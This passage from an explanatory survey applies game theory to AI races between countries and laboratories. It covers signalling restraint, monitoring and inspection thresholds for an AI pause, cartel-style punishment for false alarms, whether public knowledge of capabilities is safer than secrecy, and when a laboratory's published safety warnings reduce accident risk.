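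A guarantee of this kind would solve both the signalling problem and the problem of the growing prize, but only if the adversary could check it. The adversary would need to know that the systems it had seen were safe and that there were no others. Patell and Guest consider both claims hard to verify, and the second might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States. Developers also have no reliable way to make a model refuse every dangerous request.

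Even with a perfect guarantee that an AI would refuse to design weapons, people could still use its discoveries in physics or biology to build them. Blocking all such research would mean giving up much of the benefit of advanced AI. Rules for how weapons behave are easier to apply when they are narrow. A missile can follow a ban on crossing a border using only its position, whereas a weapon that may fire only in self-defence has to detect an attack, and either side might try to fool it.

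### How much reassurance is enough

Patell and Guest's most hopeful argument is that few adversaries will be certain that the worst will happen. An adversary may doubt that an overwhelming AI advantage is possible, that the United States will get it first, or that Americans would use it to destroy other countries' independence. It may also expect the advantage to be temporary, in which case a commitment only has to last until the adversary catches up.

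These doubts can matter a lot. Suppose an adversary would lose 20 units of value under American domination and 2 by attacking first. It should attack only if it thinks the chance of domination is above 10%. If it is certain that the United States will gain the advantage, it has to be at least 90% sure of American restraint to hold off. If it thinks there is only a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 50% chance that the United States would get it first, it needs to be only 60% sure.

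Some experts would put the first of these chances lower. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that advanced AI will not let any country safely disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, partly because nobody could test such an attack in advance. But Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe, and a leader who wrongly fears a disarming strike may still attack.

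The adversary must be more confident of American restraint when it fears a larger loss from domination. If that loss were 200 instead of 20, the adversary would have to be 96% sure of restraint, even with the same doubts about American AI.

A rival that would not start a war may still race, because racing would harm it much less. Suppose domination would mean a loss of 20, and racing would protect the rival as well as an attack would, but at a loss of only 0.5. The rival would then race whenever the chance of domination was above 2.5%. With the same doubts, it would have to be 90% sure of American restraint to forgo racing, compared with 60% to forgo an attack. So Patell and Guest's argument is stronger for preventing war than for slowing a race.

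### Whether a signal outlasts its sender

A signal about intentions is evidence about the people who sent it, and they may leave office or change their minds. Patell and Guest call this the type-shift problem. They add that adversaries may expect power itself to make leaders more aggressive. Yoder quotes Fearon's related point that long-term promises do not "attach as directly to the person of the leader" as promises made in a crisis.

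Even slow leadership change can reduce a rival's trust a lot. Suppose a rival is 90% sure that a programme's leaders are restrained, and each year there is a 5% chance that restrained leaders will give way to unrestrained ones. Without new evidence, the rival's confidence falls to 77% after three years and 73% after four. If it needs at least 75% confidence to hold back, it will do so for three years and then race, even though it has seen nothing worrying.

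In Patell and Guest's model, an adversary should attack if the chance that a restrained state will turn aggressive is greater than the cost of war divided by the cost of domination. If war costs 2 and domination costs 20, the limit is again 10%. This calculation assumes that a state that turns aggressive will exploit its advantage, but its new leaders will hold back if the penalty for exploitation is larger than their gain from it. A change of leaders is therefore most damaging to assurance that rests on good intentions, since it undoes a penalty only if the new leaders want domination more than the penalty's designers allowed for.

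How much a costly signal reveals about future governments depends on the kind of cost. Money one government has sunk is almost no evidence of the next one's intentions. Instalment costs are slightly better evidence, because each new government must decide whether to keep paying. If it stops, its rivals learn that something has changed. Continued payment is weaker evidence, since a government waiting for its chance would also keep paying. Collateral held abroad binds every successive government.

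Laws can also bind successors. A later legislature can repeal them, but a repeal would take time and happen in public, which would give rivals some warning. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could require the president to consult Congress before a first strike. The law would have to cover attacks by AI-designed weapons, which might be over in hours without any soldiers taking part. A bill introduced in 2014 would not have covered such attacks, because it applied only to combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week.

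AI models change faster than governments, so evidence about a particular model goes out of date sooner. If a developer spends heavily on training its current model to refuse to help attack another country, that is some evidence of the developer's priorities, but the next model may behave differently. Anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can also undo this training cheaply. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the public documents that describe how a model should behave, and changing those documents only through a public process. A government could still use a secret model with different rules.

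A more ambitious proposal is to build AI systems that refuse to help develop any successor without the same restrictions. Patell and Guest think this would be extremely difficult, because developers cannot yet reliably control the behaviour of even one model. It would also be dangerous, since people may need to correct an AI system's goals after a mistake, and someone with bad intentions could use the same method to make harmful rules permanent.

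## How much monitoring is enough to deter cheating

Monitoring deters cheating when a programme expects to lose more from discovery than it would gain from the violation, so inspectors do not have to see everything. But they will sometimes report a violation that never happened. Because an agreement deters cheating only if it acts on inspectors' reports, it will sometimes punish a party that kept its word.

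Economists worked out much of the theory for price-fixing cartels. Cartel members, like parties to an AI pause, all gain from joint restraint, but each can gain more by cheating in secret, and they have no court to enforce the deal.

### Price wars without a cheat

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) describes a cartel whose members agree to produce less to keep the price high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce, and the price falls both when someone overproduces and when demand is weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. When the market price drops below it, they all go back to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then resume limiting output.

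If the trigger price and the length of the price war are well chosen, no firm cheats, because producing more would make a price war too likely. Price wars still happen whenever demand is weak enough. Every firm can work out that the others complied, but they all carry out the price war anyway. If they ignored low prices that they knew came from weak demand, firms could overproduce without risk and the cartel would fall apart.

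In Green and Porter's worked example, weak demand sets off a price war about once a year, and each one lasts ten weeks. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for an American railway freight cartel of the 1880s. In the model, the price wars sustain the cartel by deterring cheating, though economists had usually read such episodes as failed attempts at collusion. An AI agreement that lapsed for some months after ambiguous evidence and then resumed might also be working as intended.

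Firms in the best version of this cartel also restrain themselves less than would be most profitable in good times, so that they need fewer and shorter price wars. By the same logic, two AI powers might do better with a cap on the size of training runs than with a complete halt, if the cap left each of them less to gain by cheating.

The analogy with cartels does not hold for the harm that punishment does. Prices recover after a price war, but a few months of racing leave both sides with more capable AI systems, which a later truce does not remove. False alarms are therefore likely to do more harm to an AI agreement than to a cartel.

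### How many violations inspectors must catch

The simplest way to punish cheating is to end the agreement permanently at the first alarm. Suppose that in each period a country gets C if both sides comply, T if it cheats while the other complies, and P if the agreement has broken down and both race. A payoff next period is worth a fraction *d* of the same payoff now. Inspectors raise an alarm with probability *b* if a country cheats and with probability *a* if it complies.

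Let V be the average payoff per period of a country in a working agreement. Some of V comes from this period's cooperation and the rest from a future in which a false alarm may have ended the agreement:

V = (1 − d)C + d[(1 − a)V + aP]

Rearranging gives the amount that a country would lose in a breakdown:

V − P = (1 − d)(C − P) / (1 − d(1 − a))

Cheating for one period gains a country (1 − d)(T − C), measured on the same scale. It also raises the chance of a breakdown from *a* to *b*, at an expected cost of d(b − a)(V − P). A country complies if this cost is at least as large as the gain. Substituting the expression for V − P gives the condition:

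d(b − a)(C − P) ≥ (T − C)(1 − d(1 − a))

The table below uses the payoffs from Gan's model of an AI pause, which are 3.2 for T, 2.5 for C and 1 for P.

| False alarms per period | Detection needed if *d* is 0.9 | Average payoff from the agreement if *d* is 0.9 | Detection needed if *d* is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 2.5 | 31% |
| 10% | 20% | 1.8 | 46% |
| 30% | 49% | 1.4 | 75% |

If inspectors never raise a false alarm and the countries are patient, catching one violation in twenty is enough to deter cheating. A country that cheats gains 0.7 once but risks losing 1.5 in every later period.

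False alarms weaken deterrence by making the outcomes of cheating and complying more alike, and by making the agreement likely to fail even if no country cheats, so a country that cheats has less to lose. When countries are patient, each percentage point added to the false-alarm rate requires about 1.5 more points of detection to deter cheating. If false alarms occur in more than about 65% of periods, even inspectors who catch every violation cannot deter cheating.

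Even when nobody cheats, false alarms reduce the average payoff from 2.5 to 1.8 if they occur in 10% of periods and to 1.4 if they occur in 30%. They end the agreement after ten periods on average at the lower rate and after just over three at the higher rate. A country that could expect a payoff of 1 without any agreement might not think one with 30% false alarms worth negotiating.

The last column matters if the contest could end soon. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assumes that exactly one of two countries will be first to build AI that can replace people in most economically or militarily important tasks. A country that expected to get there within a few periods would care little about losing the agreement afterwards, so inspectors would have to catch many more violations to deter it.

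### Better evidence and milder punishments

A permanent breakdown is usually harsher than necessary. As in Green and Porter's cartel, the two countries could race for a fixed time after an alarm and then go back to restraint. The next table shows the shortest period of racing that still deters cheating if the false alarm rate is 10% and *d* is 0.9.

| Violations that inspectors catch | Periods of racing after each alarm | Average payoff from the agreement |
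|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35 | 1.80 |
| 30% | 4 | 2.15 |
| 50% | 2 | 2.28 |
| 90% | 1 | 2.38 |

Better detection helps even though nobody cheats, because milder punishments are then enough to sustain the agreement. The first improvements help the most. Raising the chance of detection from 20% to 30% adds 0.35 to the average payoff, while raising it from 50% to 90% adds only 0.10.

*The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Kandori, 1992) proves a general version of this result. As signals become more informative in Blackwell's sense, players can sustain every outcome they could before, and usually more. This is consistent with the earlier example in which a secretly read test destroyed cooperation, because the countries in that example played only once and only one of them saw the result, whereas Kandori's players meet repeatedly and all see the same signal.

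Evidence also varies in strength, so an agreement has to specify how strong it must be to count as an alarm. *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Pearce, Abreu and Stacchetti, 1990) found that under certain conditions the most efficient arrangements never use intermediate punishments. After each period, the players either carry on with the best available outcome or switch to an extreme one. Pearce later explained, in a passage quoted in an economist's blog post, *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), that a milder punishment has to follow a wider range of evidence, including evidence that innocent players often produce.

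Suppose inspectors find strong evidence against 20% of cheats but only 1% of compliant countries, and weak evidence against another 30% of cheats and 9% of compliant countries. Racing for two periods after any evidence deters cheating and gives an average payoff of 2.28. Racing for four periods, but only after strong evidence, also deters cheating and raises the average payoff to 2.45. The second policy requires a government to do nothing about weak evidence, which could be hard to defend at home.

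### Knowing who cheated

In Green and Porter's model, firms cannot tell from a low market price which of them overproduced, so punishment falls on all of them. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) showed in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* that more cooperation is possible when the evidence helps identify the cheater. If the signals that follow one player's cheating differ statistically from those that follow another's, sufficiently patient players can sustain any achievable outcome that leaves each better off than it could guarantee itself alone.

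The improvement comes from replacing shared punishments with transfers. Suppose inspectors catch half of violations, with 10% false alarms, and an accused country must give its rival computing time worth 2 in the next period. Cheating then adds an expected loss of 0.9 × (50% − 10%) × 2 = 0.72, just more than the gain of 0.7. Each country is equally likely to face a false accusation, so the transfers cancel out over time and the agreement keeps its full value of 2.5. An accused country would rather make the transfer than refuse, because it would lose 1.5 every period if the agreement broke down.

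Penalising a cheater requires evidence of which side cheated. An inspection of a particular data centre could provide it, but an unexplained rise in world demand for AI chips would not, since either side could have caused it. A country that profits from accusations has a reason to invent them, so the evidence should come from someone who gains nothing from the result.

Both sides also have to see the evidence, and much of what governments know about rivals comes from secret intelligence. Kandori (2002), in *Introduction to repeated games with private monitoring*, explains that cooperation is much harder to analyse when each player has only its own imperfect information, because the players have no common record to act on. If one country resumed racing because of a misleading satellite photograph that its rival never saw, the rival would see only an unprovoked violation. However, Kandori and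 Obara (2006), in *Efficiency in Repeated Games Revisited*, found that players can sometimes do better by using private information, basing their responses partly on their own past actions, which the others cannot see.

There is also no long record of AI inspections from which to estimate *a* and *b*. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2010), in *Repeated Games Where the Payoffs and Monitoring Structure Are Unknown*, studied players who do not know how signals depend on actions, and found conditions under which very patient players can still cooperate. The result is hard to apply to AI because it requires patience, and the countries might have to learn the error rates during a race that could end before they have done so.

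### When the inspector also has a choice

The calculations so far assume that inspections happen. But a government has to decide whether to pay for them, and a rival that expects no inspection will cheat. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes a branch of game theory in which one player checks whether another is keeping a legal obligation that the other may gain by breaking. The aim is to find an inspection plan that leads the second player to comply.

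Suppose the countries interact only once, and inspectors never raise false alarms. A country gets 2.5 by complying, 3.2 by cheating undetected, and 1 if its rival catches it cheating. It will comply if its chance of getting caught is at least (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1), or 32%. If each inspection finds half of violations, the rival has to inspect 64% of the time. If better equipment lets each inspection find 80% of violations, the rival has to inspect only 40% of the time.

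Better verification technology is used less often, so a fall in the number of inspections may mean that monitoring has improved. Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, called results like this "paradoxes of information".

If the inspecting country were certain that its rival complied, it would stop paying for inspections, and then the rival would cheat. When both choose at the same time, neither can settle on a fixed plan, and some cheating continues. Suppose each inspection costs 0.02 and a timely discovery is worth 0.4 to the inspecting country. If inspections find half of violations, they are worth paying for only if the rival cheats at least 10% of the time. If they find 80%, that figure falls to about 6%.

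An inspecting country would deter cheating completely if it could commit in advance to inspecting slightly more than 64% of the time. This is a reason to set the number of inspections by treaty instead of leaving it to each government, which would be most likely to cut inspections after years of finding nothing.

Inspecting several countries equally may waste effort. *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources* (2011), a study concerned mainly with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, examines how to divide inspections rationally among states, with emphasis on what it takes to deter each one. In the example, a country whose payoff from undetected cheating is 4 has to face a 50% chance of discovery, while a country whose payoff is 3.2 has to face only a 32% chance. An inspectorate that treated both countries alike would check one too often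 or the other too seldom.

### An AI pause with a time limit

Gan's model combines the chance of detection with the time a country needs to respond. Two countries, one six months behind the other, agree to stop advancing their AI capabilities while continuing safety research. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1 if both race. A country that advances secretly gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond in time, and the rival gets 0.6. If the rival finds out in time, it starts racing again and both get 1. The threat to restart is credible because the rival prefers 1 to 0.6.

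The payoffs are the same as in the inspection example, so a 32% chance of timely detection is again enough to deter cheating. In the repeated game without false alarms, 5% was enough. Gan's game requires more because it has only one round, so a cheater who is caught does not also lose years of future cooperation.

The response window is 12 months at the start of the pause, because the follower would need that much secret work to catch up with the leader. Inspectors make discoveries at random, at an average rate that depends on how much the countries spend on monitoring. For a 32% chance of a discovery within 12 months, they need to average about one every 31 months. Gan calls for monitoring that is intensive enough to deter cheating and cheap enough that each country still prefers the agreement to a race. In the example, each country gains 1.5 from cooperation before paying for monitoring,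 and that gain can pay for an average of at most one discovery every 18 months.

The agreement passes both tests at first, but the response window shrinks. The countries go on installing computing power during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later can catch up sooner. A programme started after one year of compliance would need 8.6 months, and one started after two years would need 5.7 months. Inspectors then have less time to find it, so they have to look harder. Once the window is shorter than 6.9 months, monitoring that deters cheating costs more than cooperation is worth. That happens in month 18.9, although the gap in capability between the countries has not changed.

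| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never begins |
| Restarting takes two months after a discovery | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never begins |

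Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the direction of these changes is more informative than the dates.

The model depends on a strong assumption that a temporary lead can be decisive. In Gan's simulation, a follower that secretly overtakes the paused leader still loses, because the leader restarts on schedule and reaches the most advanced stage first. Cheating is therefore tempting only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country could use it to disable its rival's programme.

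The threat to restart may also not be credible. If racing is as dangerous as in Gan's simulation, where it leads to catastrophe 80% of the time, a leader that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than race, so no amount of monitoring would deter the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually makes racing less dangerous and the threat more credible, so in this version the agreement can hold only between month 6.1 and month 10.4.

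### What the model leaves out

Gan assumes that every discovery is genuine. Suppose instead there is a fixed chance that a false finding restarts the race, whether or not anyone is cheating. The temptation to cheat stays the same, because a false finding would also stop a cheat. But the agreement is worth less, so the countries will pay for less monitoring. With a 10% chance of a false finding, cooperation ends around month 16 instead of month 19. With a 30% chance, it ends around month 7. If inspectors who looked harder also made more mistakes, cooperation would end sooner.

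The model also includes only the money spent on monitoring, not what an inspected country gives away. Gan notes that the openness needed to verify an arms agreement can threaten a state's security, and a commentary in War on the Rocks argues that in AI each additional measure of assurance may expose valuable information. If being watched reduced each country's payoff by 0.5, a third of its gain from cooperation, the agreement would end before month 6. Making inspections cheaper by making them more intrusive would not help much.

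Gan's game does not cover repeated renewals, private evidence or uncertainty about how advanced each side is. Repeated renewals might make cooperation easier because, as in the repeated game, a side that cheats would also lose future agreements.

### Capabilities hidden until release

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) extends its model to cover uncertainty about capability. In the model, two firms each choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate below full speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms can cooperate by keeping pace with safety knowledge, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

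In the extension, a rival cannot see a new model until its developer deploys it, after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly speeds up therefore gains a lead that its rival never closes, even if the rival starts racing as soon as it finds out. If safety knowledge advances at half of full speed and the lag is six months, the lead equals three months of development at full speed.

The effect of the lag depends on how dangerous it is to outrun safety. If the danger is low, firms cannot sustain pacing even with a very short lag. If the danger is high, pacing can last however long the lag, because a firm would not want to outrun safety even if its rival never responded. Between these extremes, pacing lasts only if the lag is below a limit that rises with the danger.

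The longest lag that still allows pacing can vary widely, as an invented case shows. Suppose a year of full-speed development multiplies a firm's profit by 2.7, a year of the rival's full-speed development cuts it by 39%, safety advances at half of full speed, and the firms discount future profits at 60% a year. If outrunning safety brings less than a 22% chance of disaster a year, the firms always race. At 26%, they can sustain pacing with a lag of up to seven months, at 30% with a lag of up to 16 months, and at 36% with a lag of nearly four years. Above 39%, they can sustain pacing at any lag. Both firms racing is also an equilibrium at every lag, so a shorter lag can make pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

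Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before deployment. An outside evaluator such as METR, an organisation that tests AI models, could work inside each company and shorten the lag before rivals learn of that progress. Fudenberg and Koh's separate paper *Racing to Ruin* examines monitoring speed when a firm that stops cannot start again. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* assumes that the rival eventually sees the truth without error, so its limits on the lag are optimistic for evaluators who can make mistakes.

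Extreme danger makes the threat to restart the race unbelievable in Gan's 2026 simulation but unnecessary in Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 model. The results differ partly because of the models' assumptions about a lone cheat. Fudenberg and Koh tie the risk to the most advanced system, so a firm that races alone creates as much danger as two firms racing together. In Gan's illustrative payoffs, one country racing alone faces a 20% risk of catastrophe and two racing together face 40%. An agreement is easier to sustain if governments believe that breaking it, even alone, would probably end badly for the country that does so.

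### Deterring a rival and being sure of it

Monitoring can deter a rational country from cheating even when cheating would probably succeed. In Gan's example, a country that cheated would have a 32% chance of timely discovery and a 68% chance of getting away with it. The agreement is stable only because the risk of discovery makes cheating a poor gamble on average.

A government might also want assurance that a secret breakout would probably fail, not only that its rival has no incentive to attempt one. If it insisted that a breakout have no more than a 10% chance of succeeding, inspectors would have to make discoveries six times as often. That would cost each country 5.2, when cooperation is worth only 1.5. Even the most monitoring that both countries would agree to pay for at the start leaves a breakout with a 51% chance of success.

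Monitoring at the level needed for deterrence also gives a government little evidence about whether its rival is complying. Suppose a government is 80% sure that its rival is complying, and a year passes in which inspectors with a 32% chance of catching a violation find nothing. Its confidence rises only to 85%, whereas with a 90% chance of detection it would rise to 98%. A government that relies on weaker monitoring has to get most of its confidence from reasoning about what its rival stands to gain and lose.

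That reasoning may be wrong. If the rival would get 4 from an undetected breakout instead of the 3.2 that its opponent assumes, a 32% chance of discovery will not stop it. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) is about treaties in which one side is unsure of the other's motives. One approach in this line of work is to aim for "excess deterrence", in effect a margin of safety above what the best estimate of the other side's payoffs requires. This margin would not deter a leader who would cheat however likely discovery was.

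Whether deterrence or reassurance matters more depends on the kind of race. In the case that Roussel and colleagues call Trust, evidence that the rival is complying is enough without a threat. In a prisoner's dilemma, such as Gan's, that evidence is useful only alongside a threat to respond. Two governments may not know which situation they are in, or may disagree about it. An inspection system designed only to deter could then leave a trustworthy rival too frightened to join.

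A monitoring system that deters cheating well can still disappoint a government that wants certainty. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, a paper on the verification of Soviet treaties, explains why. A system's reliability makes its alarms more believable, but it also makes the rival less likely to cheat, so an alarm can still leave doubt about whether the rival cheated.

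Suppose a poor monitoring system catches 40% of violations and raises false alarms 20% of the time, and the rival cheats 60% of the time because it has little to fear. An alarm then means a 75% chance that the rival is cheating. A better system catches 80% of violations with 5% false alarms, and the rival cheats only 5% of the time. An alarm now means only a 46% chance of cheating. American officials wanted verification to give unambiguous evidence, and by that standard the second system is worse, even though it prevents most of the cheating.

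## When partial information makes a race more dangerous

Better monitoring usually helps rivals that already have an agreement. Without an agreement, a competitor that learns something true about its rival may take more risks. Information about capability is especially dangerous because two rivals that learn they are evenly matched both have a reason to hurry, even if neither has broken a promise.

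### Close races and one-sided ones

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so reducing safety raises its score. The team with the highest score wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its *enmity* if a rival wins safely. At an enmity of 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

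Suppose there are two teams, enmity is 1, and the maximum capability is 2. If each team knows only its own capability, it does best to set its safety level at half its capability. If both capabilities are public, the stronger team's safety level equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. At that level, the weaker team gains nothing by cutting corners to overtake the stronger one.

| Capabilities of the two teams | Chance of disaster if each knows only its own | Chance of disaster if both are public |
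|---|---|---|
| 1.6 and 1.5 | 20% | 90% |
| 1.6 and 0.2 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.3 and 0.2 | 85% | 90% |

Public knowledge therefore lets a strong team be careful if its rival is far behind, but pushes it to take more risks if its rival is close behind. The overall effect depends on how often races are close and on how much damage secrecy does when both teams are weak. The next table gives the average chance of disaster for two teams, calculated from the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues.

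| Enmity | Maximum capability | Neither team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Both are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

A high maximum means that skill counts for more than cutting corners. Under secrecy, only weak teams take large risks, so a reckless winner usually means that both teams were weak, and that quickly becomes rare as the maximum rises. Under public knowledge, the winner takes large risks whenever the two teams are close in skill, and that becomes rare more slowly. Public knowledge is safer than secrecy when skill matters less and enmity is low.

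Complete ignorance is safest, because a team that doesn't know whether it is behind has less reason to take risks. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard the problem was. Developers today can compare their models with those their rivals have released, so the choice is now between the last two columns.

### How much a small lead matters

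In that model the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* adds luck to a race between two states for a dangerous military technology. A state's chance of winning depends on its lead in performance and on the race's decisiveness, which is how much a given lead improves the odds. A lead of 0.1 gives a 55% chance of winning at a decisiveness of 2, 65% at 6, and 88% at 20.

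Emery-Xu, Park and Trager compare the same three conditions, in which states know no capabilities, only their own, or both sides'. They prove that a race is never more dangerous when states know no capabilities than when they know only their own. Whether public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge depends on decisiveness. In their simulation, with an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, public knowledge is safer when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above.

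This happens because of close races. If two states know they are exactly level, each has a safety level in the model of 2 divided by the product of decisiveness and enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 0.9, that is 11% when decisiveness is 20, 37% when it is 6, and 100% when it is 2. As decisiveness falls, luck matters more and cutting corners helps less, so level rivals quickly become careful. Under secrecy, much of the danger comes from weak states that hope to beat a stronger one, and their incentives change more slowly. A fall in decisiveness therefore reduces the danger more under public knowledge than under secrecy.

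The reversal at high decisiveness may be small, though. If the better performer always wins, the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues, with this simulation's values, give a 49% chance of disaster under both private and public knowledge. Raising the maximum capability from 1.44 to 3 gives 13% under private knowledge and 27% under public knowledge. Public knowledge is clearly worse only in races that are decisive and depend mainly on skill.

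Nobody can observe decisiveness directly, so Emery-Xu and colleagues infer it from how confidently scientists predict progress. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing results on fission. By 1942, American and British officials could forecast the remaining work, and the United States was putting speed ahead of safety. AI developers who can predict what a larger training run will achieve are closer to the situation in 1942.

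Their other historical cases are weaker evidence. They contrast the Space Race, in which the public launch of Sputnik showed Americans that they were closely matched with the Soviet Union, with South Africa's secret nuclear programme, which prompted no comparable response. But secrecy was only one difference between the two. South Africa had no close rival, and the Space Race carried little risk of a disaster that would hit both sides.

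The model describes states, but its logic applies to companies too. Enmity is probably lower between companies, which favours openness, since the loser of a commercial race can often still make money. The hopeful half of the result is less secure for both companies and states because it assumes fixed budgets, which Emery-Xu and colleagues justify by arguing that such races are short. A company that learns it is far behind might raise more capital instead of giving up, and a government might start a crash programme.

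### A safety warning that reveals a lead

A safety warning can also give rivals information about a laboratory's capabilities. Ding models a laboratory that has found verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability in its own AI. If it publishes a warning, defenders can prepare, for instance by repairing vulnerable software. The warning proves only that the danger exists, but advanced projects produce such evidence more often, so a rival also learns that the laboratory may be ahead. The paper opens with the example of Anthropic's April 2026 warning about its Claude Mythos Preview model.

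The rival decides whether to accelerate its own research. Proof of danger makes rushing look riskier, but falling behind makes catching up more valuable. Suppose 60% of laboratories with this proof are advanced, and the rival accelerates if it thinks the sender is more than 50% likely to be advanced. Acceleration reduces an advanced sender's payoff by 3 and a less advanced sender's by 1. A sender gains 2 from warning the rival, but checking and preparing the evidence reduces its payoff by anywhere from 0 to 10.

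If the rival always accelerated after a warning, no advanced laboratory would publish one, because it would lose 3 and gain only 2. Warnings would then come only from less advanced laboratories, and the rival would have no reason to accelerate. If the rival never accelerated, both kinds of laboratory would warn equally often. The rival would then think a laboratory that published a warning was 60% likely to be advanced, and would want to accelerate.

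In equilibrium the rival therefore accelerates only some of the time, with a probability *x* that leaves its belief at exactly 50%. An advanced laboratory warns if its cost is below 2 − 3*x*, and a less advanced one if its cost is below 2 − *x*. The rival's belief is 50% when

0.6 × (2 − 3*x*) = 0.4 × (2 − *x*)

so *x* is 2/7, or 29%. If the benefit of warning rises to 4, the same calculation gives 4/7, or 57%.

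A larger benefit from warning would at first increase warnings from advanced laboratories proportionally more, since they were more reluctant to warn. The rival's belief that a sender was advanced would rise above 50%, and the rival would accelerate more often. This would discourage advanced laboratories from warning until the belief returned to 50%. Doubling the benefit doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one provokes the rival, so the rival accelerates four times as often overall. The share of senders that are advanced would not reveal this, because it stays the same.

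### When warnings still reduce accidents

Suppose also that a warning cuts the chance of an accident by 2 percentage points, that the rival's acceleration raises it by 4, and that an accident would mean a loss of 25 for the laboratory. The reduction in risk from the warning is then worth 0.5 to the laboratory, and any further benefit of warning comes from outside, such as a subsidy or good publicity. The table covers only laboratories that have evidence of a danger.

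| Benefit of warning | Laboratories that warn | Chance the rival accelerates after a warning | Rival's belief that the sender is advanced | Overall chance that the rival accelerates | Change in accident risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no outside reward) | 3% | 7% | 50% | 0.2% | −0.06 |
| 2 | 14% | 29% | 50% | 3.9% | −0.12 |
| 4 | 27% | 57% | 50% | 15.7% | +0.08 |

Ding proves that voluntary warnings always reduce accident risk when there are no outside rewards. A laboratory that gains only from preventing accidents will spend resources on publishing a warning only if it prevents more harm than the rival's response causes. The same accident would hit both laboratories, so a warning that makes the publisher safer reduces the risk for both.

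A small reward for warning can help, because laboratories ignore the harm an accident would do to others and so warn too rarely. In the example, the safest reward is 1.75, and with a reward above 3.5 warnings do more harm than good. Real laboratories probably get some reward for warning, through publicity and a reputation for responsibility, so the proof does not fully cover them. The proof also fails if a warning protects a laboratory's own customers while the rival's haste endangers other people.

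Compulsory publication would remove the selection that discourages the rival from accelerating. If every laboratory with such evidence had to publish it, the rival would think each sender 60% likely to be advanced and would always accelerate. In the example, each warning would then add 2 percentage points to the accident risk. This is a serious objection to a universal publication rule, which looked attractive as a remedy for developers hiding bad results.

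A confidential channel to defenders works better. Suppose it reaches fewer of them and cuts accident risk by 0.8 points instead of 2, so that a private report is worth 3.7 to the laboratory, compared with 4 for a public warning. An advanced laboratory now gives up only 0.3 by avoiding publicity. If the rival accelerated after more than 10% of public warnings, every advanced laboratory would report privately, so the rival would have no reason to accelerate after a public warning. The chance of acceleration after a public warning therefore falls from 57% to 10%, and the overall effect changes from raising accident risk by 0.08 points to lowering it by 0.55. The channel must not leak, since the rival would learn as much from a leaked report as from a public one.

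Some of these results depend on simplifications. The belief stays at exactly 50% only because there is one rival with one threshold. If rivals differ in how costly acceleration is, the belief rises a little with the reward, though acceleration still becomes more common. Real warnings often come with test scores, from which the rival can learn about progress directly. The rival also has to think it can still catch up, because otherwise evidence of progress would discourage it.

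The main mechanism should still work between states, because a government that learns of a dangerous capability can draw the same inference about who is ahead. The guarantee about accidents is less likely to hold. A government may want to keep a newly discovered software flaw for spying, in which case it would lose a weapon by warning defenders. And if the danger would harm only its enemies, it has no accident of its own to prevent.

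### Warnings that rivals don't believe

The rival Ding describes accepts the evidence of danger and disagrees only about what to do next. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, is about a rival that distrusts the evidence itself. Two laboratories each have a private warning system, and each decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

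One result is what the paper calls a hysteresis trap. Each laboratory fears losing its place in the race, so it sets too high a threshold of risk for acting. Even a compelling warning then fails to produce joint action. Sharing evidence may not get the laboratories out of the trap, because selective disclosure undermines trust in that evidence.

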